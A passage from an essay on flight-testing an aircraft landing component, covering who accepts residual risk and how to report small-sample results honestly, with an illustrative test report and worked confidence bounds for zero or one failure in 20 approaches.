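Finally, someone has to accept the risk that remains. The committee asked who assesses each risk, who has the authority to accept it and who is responsible if the system fails. Michael Pacini, a test squadron commander whom Prince interviewed, said that without any testing the Air Force would pass all the risk to its operational crews, while endless testing would never deliver an aircraft. Testers can show a commander where a decision lies between these extremes, but they should not use a pass mark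 to conceal the choice. The people exposed to the risk, such as the crew or residents under the flight path, are often not the ones who accept it, which is another reason to state the risk plainly.

### How to report a small sample

"The system completed 20 approaches without a failure" is true but suggests that the system is safe. "Testing was insufficient to show reliability" is also true but suggests that something went wrong. A useful report gives the result, its limits and the decision it supports. For an invented campaign, it might read:

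> Version 4 of the landing component completed 20 approaches, one per sortie, in 17 combinations of wind, sun, markings and haze. The team defined a failure beforehand as a position error above 10 metres, and none occurred. The team broke off two other approaches because of traffic, before the component was in use. If the 20 approaches were independent, the failure probability averaged over the sorties flown is below 14%, with 95% confidence. These flights do not show that the component meets the objective of one failure in 10,000 approaches, nor do they give evidence that it does not. The test had a 94% chance of detecting a 4-metre change in average error, but only a 42% chance of detecting a 2-metre change. The team recommends further flights with a safety pilot on board. The programme's airworthiness authority has accepted the risk of those flights only.

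The two interrupted approaches belong in the report because readers may disagree about whether they were failures. Counting them as failures would make the result two failures in 22 approaches and raise the upper limit to 26%.

A team that prefers a Bayesian statement has to specify its prior. With a uniform prior, 20 approaches without a failure give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 13%, which is close to the confidence bound.

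Testers need the same restraint when they interpret a failure. One failure in 20 approaches is an observed rate of 5%, but the 90% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.3% to 22%. A component that meets an objective of one failure in 10,000 would fail at least once in 20 approaches only about 0.2% of the time, so the failure is strong evidence that the component misses that objective, but hardly any evidence that it would miss an objective of one in ten.
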